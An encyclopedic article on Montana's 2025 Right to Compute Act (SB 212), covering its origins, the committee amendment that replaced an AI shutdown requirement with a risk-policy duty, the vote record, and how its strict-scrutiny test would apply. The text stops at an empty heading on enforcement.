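# Montana's Right to Compute Act (SB 212)

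## Where the bill came from and the case its supporters made

Montana's Right to Compute Act is a 2025 state law that limits the power of state and local government to restrict the private ownership and lawful use of computing tools, from laptops and software to networks and artificial intelligence. Senator Daniel Zolnikov, a Republican from Billings, introduced it as Senate Bill 212, and Governor Greg Gianforte signed it on 16 April 2025. No other state had such a law, according to *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), an analysis by MultiState, a firm that follows state legislation. MultiState was then tracking 986 AI bills in the 50 states, and the best-known proposals put new duties on companies that build or use AI. Montana's law instead requires government to justify a restriction under the most demanding test American courts use.

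### The constitutional background

The Act relies on two provisions in Article II of the Montana constitution, the state's declaration of rights. Section 3 protects the rights to acquire, possess and protect property, among others, and Section 7 protects freedom of expression. In the findings of the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025), lawmakers declare that these rights "also embody the notion of a fundamental right" to own and use technological tools.

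Courts protect fundamental rights more closely than ordinary interests. A law that burdens only an ordinary interest needs just a rational connection to a legitimate purpose, and the government usually wins. When a law burdens a fundamental right, courts apply strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that the law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more than that interest requires.

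According to the headnotes to the Montana Supreme Court's *Planned Parenthood v. State* (2024), a court first presumes that a statute is constitutional, and the challenger has to prove otherwise. Once the court finds that the statute infringes a fundamental right, the burden shifts to the State. In that case, the right was privacy, and the statute required parental consent before a minor's abortion. The Montana Supreme Court counted a minor's control over her reproductive decisions among her most fundamental rights, found the State's justification inadequate and struck the law down.

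The Montana constitution has a section on privacy, section 10, but none on computing. The legislature found that the right to compute falls under two other rights, in sections 3 and 7, and Montana's courts are free to disagree about what those sections protect. Even if they do, the Act's test still binds agencies and local governments as an ordinary statute. However, a later legislature can amend or repeal a statute, which is one reason New Hampshire Representative Keith Ammon pursued the same idea as a constitutional amendment.

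### The sponsor and the think tank

Zolnikov had been writing technology law for twelve years by then. In 2013, as a 26-year-old freshman in the state House, he won passage of a law requiring the government to get a warrant before obtaining an electronic device's location. TheBlaze's *Meet the Montana Lawmaker Who's Been Called the Face of Online Privacy* (2013) described the law as historic. According to a profile by Murphy (2025), a "black helicopter award" sat on his desk that year, a jab at privacy ideas that some likened to conspiracy theories. Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency came a few months later.

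Daniel Zolnikov's own biography, *About Daniel*, lists laws protecting reporters' electronic communications and giving utility customers ownership of their smart-meter data. He chaired the House Energy and Technology Committee from 2017 to 2020 and has worked outside politics as an energy developer and consultant. In 2023, by then a senator, he sponsored a consumer data privacy act that passed unanimously. In 2025 he carried the Right to Compute Act, along with bills to protect brain data and to extend the privacy act to smaller companies.

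Zolnikov, who wrote the Act, has also sponsored privacy regulation, and he reconciles the two by appealing to property rights. "You don't get to innovate with my data without my consent," he said in an interview for American Thinker's *Montana* (2025), adding that companies may innovate as they like so long as they stay off his side of the line. On this view, a company needs permission to use a person's data, and government needs a very good reason to interfere with a person's machine. The two principles can conflict, because a privacy law restricts what a company may do with its databases and algorithms, and the Act's definition of computational resources is broad enough to include both.

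The bill came from the Frontier Institute, a free-market think tank in Helena, as Pluribus News' *Right to compute bills push back on AI regulation* reported early in 2025. The institute's stated mission includes keeping "the spirit of the Western frontier alive" through public policy and education. The State Policy Network (2021), a coalition of free-market state groups that includes the institute, described it in its first year as a one-person organization. Zolnikov, the senator who sponsored the bill, serves on the institute's board, according to Pluribus News' *Montana emerges as tech policy leader*.

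The institute's funding is only partly public. In a statement reproduced in Consumer Watchdog's *Frontier Institute*, the institute says it takes no state or federal money and does no contract research. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group hostile to the institute, calls it Koch-funded. InfluenceWatch's *Frontier Institute*, an entry in a directory of advocacy organizations, reports that it is funded by gifts from individuals, foundations and corporations and does not disclose its donors. Some funders disclose their grants, and Cause IQ's *Frontier Institute* lists $56,000 from the Educational Promise Foundation, $55,500 from the Atlas Network and $26,500 from the Mercatus Center. These sources do not show whether any technology company has donated.

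The Frontier Institute (2024) commissioned and funded a long study of the Montana Supreme Court that places *Armstrong*, a 1999 decision, in a "Toxic Trio" of rulings. *Armstrong* is one of the precedents on which the court relied in the parental consent case. A year later the institute asked the legislature to write the same strict scrutiny test into statute for computers. These positions are consistent if the aim is for elected lawmakers, rather than judges, to choose which rights get this protection. But the Act's strength depends on the court whose rights decisions the study criticized.

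### The 2023 precedent: a right to mine

Zolnikov had already introduced a narrower bill, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 178* (2023), which covered digital asset mining. Miners use computers to process cryptocurrency transactions in return for new coins, and like data centers, they use a lot of electricity. The bill opens by stating that mining "has often faced difficulty with regulations at the state and local level". Gianforte signed it on 2 May 2023, according to Montana Free Press' *2023 Capitol Tracker* (2023).

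Its zoning provision is now section 76-2-1003 of the Montana Code, the Montana Legislature's *Right to mine digital assets* (2025). Cities and counties may not keep mining businesses out of areas zoned for industry or impose requirements on miners that they do not also impose on data centers. They may stop people from mining at home only through existing noise ordinances. A mining business already operating when the bill was signed may continue despite later changes to zoning or regulations.

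This is a different kind of law from the 2025 Right to Compute Act. It names a trade and forbids particular local rules, so a county attorney can tell from the text which rules are prohibited. Outside those specific protections, a county could burden miners as heavily as it liked, provided data centers bore the same burden. The 2025 Act protects computing infrastructure in general, including data centers, and uses a general test that has to be argued case by case instead of a short list of forbidden rules.

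### What supporters argued

Supporters argued that a computer is a tool like any other. "The right to compute is basically the right to use technology," Zolnikov told Murphy while the bill was pending, citing tools, vehicles and the printing press as comparisons. Tanner Avery, who directed the Frontier Institute's Center for New Frontiers, told Pluribus News that "the use of technology is an extension of fundamental rights".

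The printing press is the better of these comparisons. People write, publish and organize with computers, and a state that licensed word processors would face constitutional problems even without a new statute. The vehicle comparison weakens the supporters' case, because states register vehicles, license drivers and cap speeds, and nobody expects a compelling interest behind each rule. The printing press comparison makes a good case that some computing deserves strong protection as expression. It does much less to justify such protection for a warehouse full of servers. The servers are property, but states regulate property too, including quarries.

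Supporters also wanted to guard against broad AI laws. Avery said the bill was partly a response to the more than 600 AI-related state bills of the year before, and he warned that requirements on developers and on businesses using AI could stifle startups and open-source models. Zolnikov said, "Most states are going in the wrong direction because of fear mongering." The Abundance Institute (2025), a group that promotes emerging technologies, later gave Montana legislators a list of state policies "not to follow", including Colorado's AI Act, California's SB 53 and the bans on AI therapy in Nevada and Illinois.

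The Act binds only governments in Montana, so it cannot protect a Montana company from a Colorado statute. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Some States Are Resisting Unnecessary AI Regulations* (2025) recommends the Act as a model but adds that such laws do not remove the need for a federal moratorium on state AI rules. The Act was also partly meant to send a message. Zolnikov told Pluribus News that he wanted people to notice that "Montana went the opposite way of most states". Lawmakers continued to regulate AI in the same session, passing bills on election deepfakes, intimate images, the theft of a person's likeness and government use of AI to classify people.

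The most lawyerly argument concerned the standard of review. Appleseed AI's *The Right to Compute* explains it with a story about a boss who orders his sales staff to write every letter by hand. An employee appeals to the vice president with evidence that the policy is foolish. The boss has no evidence, but the vice president upholds the policy because she can think of reasons he might have had. Courts treat ordinary economic legislation in roughly the same way, accepting any conceivable justification, even one the legislature never considered. Under the Act, the government has to name its own compelling purpose and show that it needed the restriction to achieve it. In March 2026, Kendall Cotton, the institute's founder and chief executive, discussed the Act's history and reach, and why other states might copy it, with a legal audience on the Lawfare podcast *Should AI Laws Be Subject To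 A Higher Standard?* (Frazier and Cotton, 2026).

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, another free-market think tank, said that a right to compute treats innovators as "innocent until proven guilty". That overstates the protection a little, because if Montana courts follow the sequence in *Planned Parenthood*, a challenger must still show that a rule infringes the right before the government has to prove anything. The Act also changes less for speech than the handwritten-letter story implies, since a law that directly restricts expression already faces a tougher test than rational basis. The Act adds most in areas that courts usually leave to legislators and councils, such as permits, zoning and conditions on a business.

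Supporters' last argument was that the Act would attract investment. In a 2024 report, which American Thinker summarizes, the Frontier Institute called Montana a "world-class" destination for computing, citing its cool, dry climate, low risk of natural disaster and existing fiber-optic lines. The institute argued that recognizing a right to compute would be a major step toward making the state a hub for data centers. Developers were already looking at Montana. In December 2024, the utility NorthWestern Energy announced plans to supply up to 400 megawatts to two data centers, according to the Montana Environmental Information Center (MEIC). Those plans predate the Act, so they can't be credited to it.

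### Objections about need and motive

Eric Gastfriend, executive director of Americans for Responsible Innovation, which campaigns for AI rules, called the right to compute "deeply out of touch". He told Pluribus News that polls show overwhelming public support for some rules on AI, and that lawmakers had already acted too late on social media. A simpler objection is that nobody was stopping Montanans from using computers.

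The James Madison Institute, a Florida think tank that favors such laws, acknowledges in *Safeguarding Computational Liberty in America* that most Americans assume their freedom to use computing power is secure, but argues that legislatures and governors "from California to New York" are eroding it. The examples supporters gave are weaker than that claim suggests. A press release for the national right-to-compute campaign, published in the Journal of Cyber Policy as *Montana Governor Signs Right to Compute Act into Law* (2025), contrasts the Act with California's SB 1047 and Virginia's HB 2094, both of which governors had vetoed. SB 1047 would have placed requirements on powerful frontier AI models, not on personal laptops.

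Supporters could point to a grievance within Montana. Blockworks' *Montana Crypto Mining Bill Passes House, Headed to Governor's Desk* quoted Zolnikov in 2023 as saying that Bitcoin miners "have been facing discrimination at the local level", in Montana as well as elsewhere. But his mining law had dealt with much of that two years before the Right to Compute Act, so the case for the Act was mostly preventive. A law about rights can reasonably be preventive, but the argument for it then depends on a forecast. Avery expected the coming wave of AI laws to do more harm than the technology, while Gastfriend expected the technology to do more harm.

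Supporters also answer that the Act leaves plenty of room to regulate. The James Madison Institute's *The Journal, Fall 2025* (2025) says a right to compute "merely forbids broad, preemptive bans on tools" and preserves enforcement against fraud, harassment and safety risks. The point about enforcement is fair, since the Act names deception and harmful deepfakes among the compelling interests. But the quoted description understates the Act's reach, because the enacted text covers permits, conditions and administrative practices as well as bans.

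Gizmodo's *Right-to-Compute Laws Are Spreading Across the US, as Electricity Bills Skyrocket* addresses the motive behind these laws by comparing them to right-to-work statutes, which are also framed in terms of individual freedom, and relays a warning that large corporations may benefit most. Some Montanans have made related complaints. The Northern Plains Resource Council's *Press Pause on Data Centers* argues that developers have no rules to follow and that local control has weakened, though it does not attribute this to the Act alone. Mark Morse, who chairs the Yellowstone County Commission, was speaking about the Act when he said, "We don't know what we have the power to do" (Vanderby, 2026, *How MT's Right to Compute Act stymies data center regulation*).

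Supporters reply that regulation itself favors large companies, because they can absorb compliance costs that would put a small one out of business. Ammon, the New Hampshire sponsor, said he did not want "three giant companies controlling the whole space". The national campaign presents itself as a volunteer movement against corporate monopoly, although its technical support comes from Haltia.AI, a Dubai startup, and a consortium of AI and blockchain companies.

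This reply works reasonably well for rules on AI models but hardly addresses data centers, where the complaint is about water and electricity and the developer is seldom a hobbyist. The benefit to that industry was deliberate, and the Frontier Institute's 2024 report had advertised it. Small firms can use the Act too. Fairbanks (2026) reported in *Missoula AI company sues city over data center restrictions* that CubCloud AI, a Missoula company, sued its city in November 2026 over a zoning change that blocks data centers. The company's lawyers come from the Goldwater Institute in Arizona and are working through the Big Sky Legal Project, whose page is on the Frontier Institute's website.

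## From introduction to signature, January to April 2025

Legislative staff assigned a drafter to Zolnikov's request on 23 September 2024, according to LegiScan's bill tracker, *MT SB212* (2025). The draft reached legal review on 13 January 2025 and went through editing, proofing and a final check in eleven days. Zolnikov introduced it as Senate Bill 212 on 24 January, and Gianforte signed it 82 days later. The only change to the text, made in its first committee, removed the bill's main safety requirement, which many descriptions of the Act still include.

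### The first hearing

The Senate sent the bill to its Energy, Technology and Federal Relations Committee, which held a hearing on 30 January. The bill's published history lists the dates of this hearing and the House hearing in March, but not the witnesses or their testimony. The surviving arguments from the week of the Senate hearing are statements to the press. Pluribus News published Zolnikov's and Avery's arguments for the bill and Gastfriend's against it, but did not report that any of them testified.

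The timing suited the bill's supporters. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI model competitive with American ones, was in the news that week, and Pluribus News reported that it had given opponents of regulation another argument. President Trump had also just rescinded the Biden administration's 2023 executive order on AI. The bill's preamble already cited the need for a "competitive edge over adversarial nations".

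### What the committee changed

The bill that Zolnikov introduced, the Montana Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 212* (2025), combined the new right with duties for anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure, such as electric substations, wastewater plants, dams and oil refineries. The deployer had to be able to disable the AI system's control and return the facility to human control within a reasonable time. Before a full shutdown, it had to consider the disruption that might follow. It also had to maintain a risk management policy, review it every year and test it. The policy had to include a fallback mechanism and a plan for running the facility without the AI.

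The committee replaced all of this with a single duty. The enrolled text, the final version sent to the governor, requires the deployer to "develop a risk management policy after deploying the system". The policy must be reasonable and consider a recognized framework, such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology's. A plan written to meet federal requirements also counts.

This loosened the duty considerably. The introduced bill would have required the operator of an AI-controlled dam to be able to run the dam without AI and to test the plan for doing so. The Act requires the operator to write a policy, but it sets no deadline and does not require anyone to test the policy or review it later. A sensible policy would probably cover shutdown anyway, but the operator only has to consider the frameworks' guidance, not follow it.

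The new wording is stricter in one small respect, because it names outside standards and the introduced bill named none. One of the standards the committee added is "ISO/IEC 4200", apparently an error for ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard for managing AI systems. The error remained in the enrolled text.

The committee also narrowed the range of systems that trigger the duty. The introduced bill covered any machine learning system that controlled a critical facility, even in part. The enrolled text covers only "critical" AI, which it defines as a system designed and deployed to make a consequential decision, or to be a substantial factor in one. It then lists exclusions, beginning with systems intended for narrow procedural tasks. An operator could argue, for example, that software that only adjusts a valve falls under this exclusion and needs no policy.

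Two other changes gave government more room. The introduced bill let government restrict computing only for a compelling interest "in public health or safety". The committee cut those words, and the definition of a compelling interest now refers to protecting the public in general. A county would have struggled to present concern about residents' electricity bills as a matter of health or safety. It can now argue that it is protecting the public, though it still has to show an interest "of the highest order" that less restrictive means cannot achieve. The broader wording also better fits one of the bill's own examples, fraud, which often costs people money without endangering their health or safety.

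The committee also cut the word "fee" from the definition of government actions, which lists the measures that must meet strict scrutiny. This strengthens a city's argument that it can charge a data center a fee without meeting that standard. The argument is far from certain to succeed, because a city may impose the fee through an ordinance or as a condition of a permit, and ordinances, conditions and permits are still on the list.

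One change made it harder for the government to justify requiring an off switch. The introduced bill named the ability to shut down AI and restore human control as an example of a compelling interest, so an agency that wanted to require an off switch at a refinery could have cited the statute. The enrolled text mentions only ensuring that such a facility develops a risk management policy. The list of examples is not exhaustive, so the agency could still defend an off switch, but it would have to establish the compelling interest itself.

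Most of the amendment relaxed the bill's requirements. It gave companies using AI in critical facilities a lighter duty and somewhat weakened the new limit on government power. The committee did not change the other three examples of compelling interests or the very broad definition of computational resources.

Zolnikov, the bill's sponsor, requested the committee amendment. The Montana Legislature published it with his name and that of the drafter, Jason Mohr, at the top, but without reasons for the changes. His request rules out the possibility that opponents of AI regulation removed a safeguard over his objection.

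This committee must also have made the cuts to the government provisions, because the bill's history lists no other amendment. After the final House vote, the bill went straight to enrolling, the preparation of the final copy. If the House had changed anything, the bill would have gone back to the Senate first.

### Unanimous in the Senate, split in the House

The committee approved the amended bill 13–0 on 25 February. The full Senate passed it 50–0 on second reading on 28 February and by the same vote on third reading on 1 March.

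Daily Montanan's *Lawmakers look to build artificial intelligence framework for Montana* covered the first of those floor votes. Zolnikov told the paper he wanted to avoid "falling in the trap of supporting big tech versus open (source)". He described the bill as a first step, saying, "Let's open the door and then start restricting in a narrow, detailed way". He said other states were "basically trying to ban everything".

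The narrow restrictions were already moving through the legislature. On the day of the Senate vote, the House voted 97–1 for House Bill 514, Representative Jill Cohenour's bill on rights in a person's name, image and likeness. Cohenour, a Helena Democrat, had a second bill on real and digitally fabricated sexual images and a third on health insurers' use of AI in decisions about care. Zolnikov co-sponsored all three. His support for them may have made Senate Democrats comfortable with his approach, although a unanimous vote can also mean that few people looked closely at SB 212.

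The House Business and Labor Committee heard SB 212 on 13 March. Two weeks earlier, the same committee had heard Cohenour's insurance bill, which BlueCross BlueShield of Montana opposed as vague. The committee approved SB 212 unanimously on 21 March, and it reached the House floor six days later. *2025 Capitol Tracker* (Olness and Dietrich, 2025), Montana Free Press's guide to the session, breaks down all but the first of the votes by party.

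| Date in 2025 | Vote | Total | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 February | Senate committee, as amended | 13–0 | not listed | not listed |
| 28 February | Senate second reading | 50–0 | 32–0 | 18–0 |
| 1 March | Senate third reading | 50–0 | 32–0 | 18–0 |
| 21 March | House committee | 20–0 | 12–0 | 8–0 |
| 27 March | House second reading | 61–39 | 58–0 | 3–39 |
| 28 March | House third reading | 61–38 | 58–0 | 3–38 |

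No Republican voted against the bill at any stage. All eight Democrats on the House committee voted for it, but less than a week later only three of the 42 Democrats in the chamber did so on the floor. At least five of the eight must therefore have switched to voting no. Opposition was slightly smaller on the final vote only because one Democrat was absent.

BillTrack50's *Montana House Business and Labor Committee* lists Katie Sullivan, the House minority leader, among the committee's Democrats. Murphy reported during the session that Sullivan had worked with Zolnikov on technology privacy bills, so the two parties' leading voices on the subject were used to cooperating. The party totals for the floor vote do not show how she voted.

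The published vote records don't include a reason for the reversal either. The amendment can't have caused it, because the bill's text did not change between 21 and 27 March. The House committee and the full House voted on the same version, which every Senate Democrat had also supported. The split did not affect the outcome, since Republicans had enough votes to pass the bill alone.

Lawmakers may also have voted without an official estimate of what the Act would cost state and local government, for example in defending lawsuits. Olness and Dietrich list no fiscal or legal note for the bill. However, their page also lists no proposed amendments, though there was at least one, so it may have left out the notes too.

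### Signature

The president of the Senate signed the enrolled bill on 2 April. The speaker of the House signed it on 8 April, and it went to the governor the same day. Gianforte signed it on 16 April. It took effect immediately because its final section made it effective on passage and approval.

LegiScan, Olness and Dietrich give 16 April as the date Gianforte signed the bill. Some accounts, including a press release from the national right-to-compute campaign, give 17 April, the day the legislature assigned the new law its chapter number. Western Montana News' *Montana Leads the Nation with Groundbreaking Right to Compute Act* dates the signing to "last Thursday", which also suggests the 17th.

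### Why many accounts describe the wrong bill

Western Montana News made a more serious error about what Gianforte signed. It reported that the law included "a shutdown mechanism and compulsory annual risk management reviews" and that restrictions must serve a "compelling public safety or health interest". These provisions were in the introduced bill, but the Senate committee had removed them seven weeks before the signing. Daily Montanan had already described the duty correctly in its report on the February vote, as a requirement to have a risk management policy.

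The official short title is probably the main source of confusion about shutdowns. A Montana bill has a formal title, printed at the top of its text, and a shorter one for tracking. The committee rewrote the formal title to replace "shutdown capabilities" with "a risk management policy", but the short title remained "Creating the Right to Compute Act and requiring shutdowns of AI controlled critical infrastructure". LegiScan shows that short title, and so did the Capitol Tracker when Montana Free Press updated it in January 2026. The short title was misleading even in January 2025, because the introduced bill required operators to be able to disable an AI system's control but did not order any shutdowns.

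Digital Policy Alert's *Right to Compute Act (SB 212)* (2025), an entry in an international policy database, describes the version of the bill introduced on 24 January. It describes the bill as "including provisions on shutdown", classifies it as a design requirement for AI and lists it as still under deliberation, although it was signed in April.

Reading the bill itself can also mislead people. The marked-up version that the Montana Legislature published after the committee vote shows the committee's deletions in strikethrough. Plain-text copies lose the strikethrough, so deleted and added words run together. The title then refers to "requiring shutdown capabilities a risk management policy", and the section on infrastructure seems to impose both the old duty and the new one. The phrases "in public health or safety" and "fee" also seem to be still in force. Even the enrolled bill ends with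 a cover page where the old and new titles run together.

Murphy's report is inaccurate in a different way. It describes the bill as adding First Amendment protections to AI, but the bill relies on the Montana constitution's protection of expression, and the rights it describes belong to the people who own and use computers.

The Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025) reproduces section 2-10-205, which requires a risk management policy but has no shutdown requirement. The section's heading included the word "shutdown" when Zolnikov introduced the bill, but no longer does. Another law may still require an operator to maintain manual controls, but the Right to Compute Act does not.

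## What the enacted law says and how its test works

The Act consists of seven short sections of the Montana Code, and two of them have most of the legal effect. Section 2-10-204 limits how government may restrict computing. Section 2-10-205 requires some operators of AI-controlled infrastructure to write a risk management policy. The other five contain the title, the findings, the definitions and clauses on intellectual property and federal law.

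### The central rule

The Montana Code Annotated's *Right to compute* (2025) contains the central rule, which is one sentence long. It applies when government limits people's freedom to own computational resources privately or to use them "for lawful purposes". Such actions "must be limited to those demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored" to a compelling government interest. Between those two parts is a clause about infringement that lawyers can read in two ways. A court applying the rule would have to answer roughly these questions:

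1. Has a state or local government body taken a kind of action that the Act covers?
2. Does the action restrict private ownership or lawful use of computational resources?
3. Does it infringe rights to property and free expression, if the challenger has to show that separately?
4. Is the government pursuing a compelling interest?
5. Is the measure demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to that interest?

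The statute does not set out these steps. The order is an interpretation, modeled on the way courts already apply strict scrutiny.

### What counts as a restriction

The Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) makes the first two questions easy for most challengers. A government entity is any unit of state or local government, including every branch and department. Government actions include policies, tests, conditions and administrative practices as well as laws and ordinances. A planning office that routinely refused to allow server rooms could therefore fall under the Act even without a written rule, although the city might object that the definition requires an action to be "enacted" and that nobody enacted this practice.

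The action must restrict the "common or intended use" of the equipment by its owner or the owner's "invitees", a word that presumably covers a cloud company's customers. Computational resources include any tool, digital or analog, that helps people store, transmit or use information. Read literally, that definition includes slide rules, filing cabinets and telephones. A city that bans texting while driving restricts a common use of a phone, but legislators probably did not intend to subject such a ban to strict scrutiny.

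The rule does not cover private restrictions. A landlord may refuse to allow server racks, an employer may forbid chatbots, and a software company may limit what its customers do with its product. The rule also does not seem to cover limits on the government's own computers, because it protects private ownership and use. It does not apply to federal restrictions because it applies only to state and local government, and under section 2-10-207 nothing in the Act preempts federal law. Section 2-10-206 provides that the Act does not change patent, copyright, trademark or trade secret law, so a company that loses a copyright case over its AI model cannot use the Act to avoid the remedy.

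The phrase "for lawful purposes" clearly denies protection to someone who uses a computer to commit fraud. But a city that bans an activity could argue that the ban makes the activity unlawful, so the Act no longer protects it. Accepting that argument would defeat the whole statute. A court would more sensibly ask whether the purpose was lawful apart from the challenged restriction.

### The infringement clause

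The central rule describes the restrictions it covers and then adds the clause "which infringes on citizens' fundamental rights to property and free expression". This clause could be a declaration that every restriction on lawful computing infringes those rights. A challenger would then only have to show that a restriction exists, and the government would have to justify it. The clause could also be a condition, so that the test applies only to restrictions that a court finds to infringe those rights.

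The grammar slightly favors reading the clause as a declaration, because a clause that begins with a comma and "which" usually adds a comment and doesn't narrow what came before. But "infringes" is singular and "actions" is plural, so the drafting is too loose for the punctuation to be strong evidence. The Montana Code Annotated's *Legislative findings* (2025) are better evidence, because they repeat the test for "any restrictions" on private ownership or lawful use and leave out the infringement clause.

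There are also decent arguments for reading the clause as a condition. Courts try to give every phrase in a statute some effect, and the clause has none if every restriction automatically qualifies. Reading it as a condition would also resolve cases like the texting ban. However, a measure that infringes a fundamental right already faces strict scrutiny under the Montana constitution, so the central rule would add very little under this reading. A challenger might also have to prove infringement of both property and expression, which would be difficult for a company that stores other firms' payroll records.

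Supporters assume the declaration reading in their commentary without arguing for it. Appleseed AI applies the test whenever state legislation affects Montanans' use of AI tools. Taylor Barkley of the Abundance Institute, writing for the James Madison Institute, paraphrases the rule without the clause. The declaration reading is probably better, mainly because of the findings, but a city's lawyers would have a respectable case against it. A court could also compromise by presuming infringement when a measure targets computing and requiring proof when a general rule happens to affect a device.

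### Compelling interests and tailoring

Courts applying strict scrutiny usually ask whether the government's goal is important enough and then, separately, whether the measure goes too far. The Act combines both questions in its definition of a compelling interest. The interest must be "of the highest order in protecting the public", and it must also be one that less restrictive means cannot achieve. Under a literal reading, a town's interest in quiet would stop being compelling if a less restrictive measure could secure it. The practical result is much the same, since a government that ignored a workable, less restrictive option should lose under either approach.

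The definition gives four examples, which do not exhaust the possibilities:

- Government may make sure that a critical infrastructure facility controlled by AI develops a risk management policy. This example covers any AI system, whereas the duty in section 2-10-205 covers only "critical" ones, so regulators have room to require policies from more facilities than the Act itself does.
- It may address conduct that deceives or defrauds the public.
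- It may protect people, especially minors, from someone who distributes deepfakes or other harmful synthetic content "with actual knowledge of the nature of that material". This fits a law against knowingly sharing a fake nude. It fits less well with a ban on the app that made the image, or with a penalty for a website that should have known what it was hosting. The state would have to defend those on other grounds.
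- It may "prevent or abate common law nuisances created by physical datacenter infrastructure".

The last example matters most to cities and counties. A common law nuisance is a judge-made concept, roughly meaning an unreasonable interference with other people's use of their land or with the rights of the community. Constant noise, vibration and fumes are familiar nuisances, but higher electricity bills and the loss of farmland don't clearly fit. A county worried about either would have to persuade a court that it involves an interest of the highest order. The word "prevent" helps local governments because it suggests that officials can act before the harm begins.

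The legislature did not define "demonstrably necessary" or "narrowly tailored", so a court would probably borrow their meaning from constitutional cases. "Demonstrably" suggests that evidence is required, and speculation about a council's possible reasons should not be enough. The text does not specify who must produce that evidence. Barkley's view that the burden moves to the government follows from ordinary strict scrutiny. Appleseed AI also concludes that the legislature must show it considered alternatives. The text requires the measure to be necessary but does not require a record of the alternatives, although a council that kept one would have a much stronger case in court.

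### An invented example: a noise limit and a ban

Suppose a company in Alder Bend, an imaginary Montana town, wants to fill an empty warehouse with servers cooled by rooftop fans. The town council considers two ordinances. One limits nighttime noise from any business to 50 decibels at its property line. The other bans any building whose main purpose is to house servers.

The noise limit and the ban are both local ordinances, so both are the kind of government action the Act can cover. Whether the noise limit restricts computing is debatable. The company may run all its servers if it keeps the fans quiet, so if quieter cooling is available at a reasonable price, the town can argue that the Act does not apply. If the company would have to switch off half its machines every night to comply, a court would probably see a restriction. The ban is plainly a restriction, because the company cannot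 use its servers in its own building. The town could reply that the company may use them elsewhere, but the Act has no exception for restrictions that people can avoid by moving.

The infringement clause could decide the case over the ban. If every restriction counts as an infringement, the company has nothing more to prove at this stage. If the company must also prove infringement, the town can argue that owning land has never included a right to use it however one likes, and that a building full of servers is not speech. A court that accepted both arguments would reject the company's claim under the Act without considering whether the town needed the ban.

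To show a compelling interest, the town would cite nuisance, and loud fans at night are about as clear a nuisance as a data center could create. The town could give the same reason for the ban. But if council members had spent the hearing talking about power bills, the company would argue that noise was an afterthought, and the town would have to argue that its concern about bills was an interest of the highest order.

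The noise limit should meet the tailoring requirement because it applies where the sound reaches the neighbors and lets the company choose how to comply, such as by buying quieter fans or building a wall. The town would still need some evidence for choosing 50 decibels over 60. If the town exempted a louder sawmill next door, the company could reasonably question how much the town cared about reducing noise.

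The ban should fail the narrow tailoring requirement, because the noise limit is a less restrictive way to protect the neighbors. The ban would also apply to a server building that nobody could hear. Fairbanks reported that CubCloud's lawyers make a similar argument about Missoula's zoning change, which they say is too sweeping to be narrowly tailored to noise, light or pollution. Alder Bend might be able to defend a narrower rule, such as a minimum distance between large cooling fans and homes.

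If the company mined cryptocurrency and the warehouse were in an industrial zone, the company could avoid most of this argument by relying on Montana's 2023 cryptocurrency mining law, regardless of the interest the town cited.

### The duty on AI-controlled infrastructure

Section 2-10-205 is the only part of the Act that imposes a duty on those who use computers. It takes its list of facilities from a 2021 trespass law, whose terms are defined in the Montana Code Annotated's *Definitions* (2025) at 82-1-601. The list includes refineries, power lines, water treatment plants, dams, rail yards, prisons, broadband cables and steel mills with electric arc furnaces, but does not name hospitals, banks or data centers. Because it was designed to keep intruders out of industrial sites, it does not necessarily identify the places where a faulty AI system would do the most damage.

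The deployer must develop its risk policy "after deploying the system". An operator could therefore put AI in charge of a wastewater plant before considering the risks. Operators can still write the policy first, which is the better order, but the act doesn't require it.

The duty also depends on whether the AI makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", a term the Act never defines. Much of the surrounding language closely matches the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Protections in Interactions with Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2024), which suggests that the Montana drafters copied that law or worked from a common source. The Colorado law defined a consequential decision as one with a significant effect on a consumer's access to, or the cost of, such things as jobs, loans, housing, insurance and health care.

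Colorado's definition suits a law about discrimination but fits infrastructure poorly. Opening a dam's spillway gate is consequential in the ordinary sense, but it does not grant or deny anyone something like a mortgage. If a Montana court adopted Colorado's definition, section 2-10-205 would cover almost no infrastructure. The ordinary meaning is therefore the better choice, though an operator would still have to guess which decisions it covers.

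Montana's exclusions are also wider than Colorado's were:

| Technology | Colorado's 2024 law | Montana's Act |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity, networking, databases and similar tools | Excluded unless they make, or are a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision | Excluded without that exception |
| Systems that detect decision-making patterns | Excluded only if not intended to replace or influence a completed human assessment without sufficient human review | Excluded without that condition |
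| Chatbots | Excluded if a use policy prohibits discriminatory or harmful content, unless they make, or are a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision | Excluded if a use policy prohibits unlawful content |

The missing exceptions could matter in practice. Security software that can cut a substation off from its network without human approval appears to be exempt. The chatbot exclusion covers technology that communicates in natural language to inform users, answer questions or generate "other content", provided that it has an acceptable use policy. An operator that let a language model run its pumps could try to claim this exclusion by citing the vendor's standard terms. The state would respond, more persuasively, that a system running pumps does more than inform users. The drafters could have settled the point by keeping Colorado's exception.

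Montana's act is in force and uses some terms from Colorado's 2024 law, which never took effect. Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement on 14 May 2026, less than seven weeks before the 2024 law was due to start, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2026). The new Colorado law, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences decisions about individuals, and it still defines "consequential decision". Its duties begin on 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by x.AI delays them, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026).

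The Montana Code Annotated still cites "ISO/IEC 4200", which seems to be a mistake for ISO/IEC 42001, the standard cited in Colorado's nearly identical passage on risk policies. The mistake should do little harm, because an operator may consider another recognized framework instead.

The final sentence of the section leaves a more serious gap. It counts a plan "prepared under federal requirements" as compliance, without requiring the plan to mention AI. The operator of a chemical plant with a federally required safety plan from before the plant installed any AI could argue that it already complies, although a court might insist on a plan that addresses the same risks.

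### Enforcement and legal rank

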